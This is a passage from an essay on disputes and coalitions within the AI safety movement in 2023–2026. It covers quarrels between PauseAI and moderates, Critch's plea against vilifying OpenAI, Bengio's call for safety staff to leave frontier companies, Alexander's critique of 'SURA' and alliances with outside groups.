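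An employee of PauseAI US replied that Elmore was right to tell people it was wrong to join an AI company, particularly if they believed the company might destroy humanity. Another reader found much of what she posted appealing and thought it useful to ask whether cooperating with the companies made people complicit. Neither addressed the complaint about insults. A campaigner can tell Anthropic's staff that their work is immoral without treating a policy advocate at the same conference as an enemy. If the advocate's account is accurate, a radical's attacks on moderates damaged this working relationship more than any moderate's wish to look respectable did.

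Moderates accuse radicals of being careless with the truth, and PauseAI's funding appeal gave them a small example. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that after the London march of February 2026, people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a closing assembly. An otherwise sympathetic attendee, who was considering a donation, said that nobody there seemed to change their mind. Each table had listed its concerns, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

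### Critch's plea for less vilification

Andrew Critch, who had worked on reducing extinction risk for about twelve years, tried to calm these quarrels early on. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he asked people to be kinder to those they disagreed with, and in particular to stop vilifying OpenAI. He was pessimistic himself, giving humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years, and he had signed the pause letter early.

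Critch thought OpenAI had helped by releasing products that let the public see what AI could do, and by speaking openly about the danger. Critics found OpenAI easier to attack than more secretive companies because it had said and released so much. If they punished it for being open, he argued, other companies would learn to say less. He also believed that AI safety advocates had been "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun from roughly 2015 to 2020, and that this was partly why LeCun's public arguments about AI risk had become worse.

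He did not want advocates to be gentle with every company, and thought the government should probably ban Microsoft from training large AI models because it had released them recklessly. One commenter replied that Microsoft could release them only because OpenAI had partnered with it, which was predictable. Another estimated, without much confidence, that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years, time that researchers could have spent on alignment. This commenter thought OpenAI was better than most companies that might have taken its place, but not by enough to make up for the lost years. The commenter also thought OpenAI deserved no special credit for releasing a profitable product, since almost any company would have done the same.

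These are good objections to Critch's favourable view of OpenAI, but they do not answer his point about incentives. A critic can hold OpenAI responsible for speeding up the race and still avoid punishing it for honesty. Three more years of harsh criticism did not silence executives and staff, who spoke more openly about the danger in 2026. Critch's prediction may still hold for companies that never began to speak openly.

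### Whether safety staff should leave the companies

In an October 2026 letter to researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He rejected the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it could be trusted with the technology. He had just spoken at the UN Security Council, where he thought Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own, but he wrote that their actions did not match their words.

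Bengio said he was not judging people who stayed, and accepted that they had access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He admitted that he had once played down the danger because he loved his work. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, had commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and needed staff, so people who left could go there. This gives him an interest in their leaving, but it also makes his request more practical than a call to resign in protest.

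Later that month Scott Alexander criticised the view that safety-minded staff must quit and cautious companies must stop on their own, which he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which was not addressed to Bengio in particular, he agreed that a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but he wanted a fallback in case governments never agree to one. If the companies that take alignment seriously were ahead, they could stop together for as long as their lead lasted and use their most advanced AIs to study alignment. They would then release a superintelligence just before a less careful rival could. This plan would be dangerous even if it went well, and it needs good safety teams inside those companies, so it would no longer be possible if those teams resigned and the race went on.

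Alexander objects to people who have no plan if the AI race continues. His objection only partly applies to Bengio, who plans to build safer AI at LawZero, outside the leading companies. Bengio would still have to explain how that work could affect what those companies release in the meantime.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had admired Alexander since he was a teenager and replied with some pain. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compared Alexander's fallback to a much cruder call for Americans to dominate AI. He wrote that the two plans differ in tone but both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build dangerous AI first. He thought the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene had gone from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones. His comparison gives too little weight to Alexander's preference for a global pause,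 but he identifies a real cost. People outside a few American companies have little reason to trust a plan that depends on those companies' good intentions.

Some staff had already chosen to leave. Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. He moved to METR, which evaluates the companies from outside, so he could keep using what he knew. But Jacob Coxon's resignation showed why it can help if others stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that support from colleagues still at Anthropic set his warning apart from similar ones by people who had left AI companies earlier. Nobody inside could have confirmed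 his fears if everyone who shared them had already left.

### Alliances with outside groups

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, responded a few days after Coxon's warning and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In its *Statement* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people should believe the companies' leaders about the danger but not trust them to write the rules, and called the idea that they were best placed to do so "horseshit". She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to address the harm AI had already done as well as future harm.

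Greer distrusted the companies and did not mention the quarrel between moderates and radicals. A moderate with close ties to Anthropic might therefore find her harder to win over than PauseAI would. Radicals would have a different problem, because she also wanted rules that did not undermine open source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. A ban on large training runs would stop new open models as well as closed ones. Both problems would remain even if everyone in AI safety were on good terms.

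Distancing made no visible difference to some outsiders. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) compared AI safety researchers to people who ignore the ordinary dangers of drones and worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly them. The joke applies to anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, including moderates.

In 2023, Critch had identified another obstacle to alliances. He wrote that people worried about extinction often dismissed those who worked on bias or unemployment as "near termist", which made both sets of problems worse. He thought the concerns belonged together because a society that is falling apart cannot cooperate against a larger danger. This kind of distancing was unrelated to the TIME article, and it may have driven away more potential allies than the argument over airstrikes did.

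By 2026 some groups had overcome this division. PauseAI organised the London march with groups concerned about present harms. In March, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside teachers' and actors' unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and a Christian leaders' group. A co-founder of the Future of Life Institute also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and coordinates their policy work and messaging. The field's internal quarrels had evidently not stopped other organisations from working with its radical groups.

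Working with other groups can blur a group's message. The attendee who disputed PauseAI's account of the London march also said the group's speaker there did not mention extinction. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI, though the volunteer tries to bring every meeting with a politician back to extinction. PauseAI therefore distances itself from some potential allies too, and refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

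### What separate groups can do

Groups with incompatible demands can reach people whom a single organisation would lose. PauseAI assumes this in its own strategy, which draws on Bill Moyer, a social movement theorist who thought a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions and rebels outside them. PauseAI sees itself as an organiser and leaves detailed policy to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. One commenter gave the example of PauseAI publicly challenging a well-known sceptic of AI risk in France, which a more institutional group would have found difficult.

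New groups can also start without old grievances. In November 2026 Katja Grace proposed Firebell, whose members would endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency and spread the word, for instance by talking to relatives or ringing bells outside laboratories. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) explained that a simple statement would be less likely to drift as the group grew. The next day 80,000 Hours, best known for its career advice, published suggestions for the millions who cannot work on AI full-time. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) argued that the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies. People who would never join PauseAI can take part in either project.

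Such groups need to be recognisably separate. A commenter on the funding appeal warned that the public would credit or blame PauseAI and PauseAI US for each other's actions as long as they shared a name. The policy advocate's refusal to donate to one because of the other suggests this had already happened.

### Whether there was a coalition to lose

The field had never agreed on a plan. Alexander recalls that until about 2023 most people in it thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race between companies. Open Philanthropy's circle and Yudkowsky's had argued with each other for years before the TIME article. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 brought many of them together with the heads of the leading AI companies, but a coalition that included those executives could not have campaigned for a pause.

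Critch published his plea a few days before that statement appeared. He began by complaining that nobody could remember his views because they did not match those of any one "tribe".
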